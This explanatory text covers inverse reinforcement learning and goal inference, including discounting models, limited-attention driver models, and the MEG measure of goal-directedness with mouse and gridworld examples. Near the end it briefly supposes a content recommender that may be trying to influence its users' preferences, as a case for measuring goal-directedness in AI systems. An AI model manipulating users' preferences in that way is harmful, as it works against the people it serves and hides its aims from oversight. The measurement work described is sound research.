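Under exponential discounting, the ratio between the two values never changes as the driver gets closer. A model that assumes it can therefore explain the stop only as a mistake or as a sign that the driver wanted the burger all along. Hyperbolic discounting and a constant desire for the burger lead to different forecasts if an equally fast road home opens that avoids the burger bar. A driver who discounts hyperbolically and chooses between the roads early will take the new one, while a driver who wanted the burger all along will not.

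Evans and colleagues analysed IRL for agents with approximately hyperbolic discounting, and others have done the same for risk-sensitive agents. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested many models from behavioural psychology and found that the wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that these errors can shrink as the model improves. This is encouraging because the worst-case theory does not guarantee such improvement.

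Limited attention is a more recent addition. Banerjee and colleagues, whose simulated driver failed to notice ice, assume that a driver plans with a picture of the road that includes only some of the objects on it. Including an object takes one unit of effort, so an unbiased driver tends to include it only if noticing it improves the plan by more than that. The model also gives each type of object, such as ice or traffic cones, a weight that makes the driver more or less likely to notice it. The analyst estimates these weights by finding the values that make the recorded trips most probable.

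The team simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights and recorded 125 trips by each. The method recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but those for parked cars less accurately. A driver who hits a parked car loses 100 points and the trip ends, so even a driver with a strong bias against noticing parked cars usually notices them, and the bias has little effect on the recorded trips. In a more realistic simulator with scenes from real roads, the method recovered the weights of 215 simulated drivers from 80 short trips each, or about 12 minutes of driving.

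In all these tests, the drivers were simulated and followed the same attention model that the researchers fitted, so the results show that the weights can be recovered when the model is right, not that the model describes people. The method also takes the reward as known, so it fixes one half of Armstrong and Mindermann's planner-reward pair to learn the other. Banerjee and colleagues leave learning both at once to later work.

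### Learning the planner from data

An analyst can try to learn the planner instead of listing biases by hand. Shah and colleagues (2019) used separate steps to learn a model of how people plan and to learn the reward. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues found significant practical challenges with this approach. Learning both from the same data without further assumptions faces the problem of the degenerate pairs.

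Jarrett and colleagues propose a compromise in which the analyst fixes some of the model's parameters in advance and learns the rest. To study doctors, for example, an analyst might fix the aim of treating patients well at a reasonable cost, and learn how flexible each doctor's decisions are or how optimistic their beliefs. The learned values describe the doctor relative to the fixed assumptions. If the assumed aim is wrong, a doctor with a different aim will look biased.

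A forecaster can choose between such models by testing them on a change that has already happened, as with the San Francisco railway. This test can't establish what the doctor values, because models that attribute different values to the doctor may make the same forecasts.

### Does any goal explain the agent?

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that every system in its framework, however simple, acts optimally for some combination of goal and beliefs, though the combination may be trivial. Finding a goal that fits an agent's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the agent pursues it. A better test is how much the goal improves predictions.

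MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a number called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). For a goal expressed as a reward U, it is

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log P_β(a | s) − log(1 / number of actions) ) ]

P_β is the causal entropy rule for the reward βU, where β sets how consistently the modelled agent pursues the goal. E averages over the agent's real behaviour, and the sum covers all its decisions. MEG therefore measures how much better the goal predicts the agent's actions than random guessing does, using the value of β that predicts them best.

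The paper's example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model also predicts 80%, and its average log probability is −0.50. Random guessing gets −0.69, so MEG, the difference, is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. The scores add up over repeated choices, so after 50 choices by the 80% mouse, the goal hypothesis would typically make the record about 15,000 times as probable as random guessing does.

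Doubling or reversing the reward doesn't change the score, because β adjusts to compensate and can be negative. A mouse that always avoids the cheese therefore also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. We can compute MEG without deciding whether the mouse wants cheese and plans perversely or dislikes cheese.

When the agent's goal is unknown, the analyst can search a family of rewards, such as those a neural network can represent, for the one that best predicts the agent's choices. This search closely resembles IRL, but the analyst uses it to measure how well any reward in the family can explain those choices.

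MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row and wind that sometimes pushed the agent towards it. They first made an optimal agent act at random on a growing share of its moves, and MEG fell towards zero for both the true reward and the best reward the network could find.

Extending the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges made the task easier. MEG for the true reward fell, although the agent still acted optimally, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence of a goal. MEG for the best reward stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a reward for reaching only those squares predicted its path better than the true reward did. That narrower reward would predict the agent's path poorly if something blocked the nearest squares.

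The result also depends heavily on what the goal may refer to. If it may refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would therefore tell us little. If the analyst leaves out what the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. Computing MEG also requires running different policies in the agent's environment, so archived trips aren't enough without a simulator or a map.

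*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) suggests instead comparing two methods of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other, by how likely each is to produce the agent's policy.

MacDermott and colleagues want to use their measure, MEG, to track goal-directedness in AI systems, such as a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. Their experiments cover only small grids, and inverse planning did very badly at predicting a more complex agent, the language-model agent in Jha and colleagues' household test. That result may reflect a poor list of goals or a poor planner rather than an agent without goals, and a low MEG score would be ambiguous in the same way.

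Random guessing is also a weak standard for a forecaster. The commuter with the three routes has a score of 0.20 per trip, but a table of past choices predicts those trips just as well. The inferred goal is useful only when it predicts better than the table, for instance on a morning with roadworks.

### Warning signs and checks

- **Very different rewards fit equally well.** Forecast the change with each of them and report the range. If the range is too wide to be useful, look for records in which the confused features vary separately, such as a free tunnel or a toll bridge.
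- **The reward changes a lot when the discount factor or a transition probability changes slightly.** Refit with several plausible values. If the forecasts agree, the reward may still be good enough for prediction, but not for deciding what the agent wants.
- **The agent makes the same apparent mistake in the same place.** Random errors should be scattered. Check whether the agent has a false belief, overlooks something or lacks the option that looks best.
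- **An experienced agent looks careless.** Ask what the agent could know that the record leaves out, and add it to the state if possible.
- **The agent keeps paying a cost for no visible benefit.** Get a longer record, including the end of the activity, or ask the agent about deadlines and plans.
- **The best-fitting goal is a list of the agent's own habits.** Restrict the goal to outcomes, such as arrival time, and fit the reward again.
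- **The goal barely improves on a table of past choices.** Compare the two on occasions when they disagree. If the goal does no better there, use a direct learner or a script instead.
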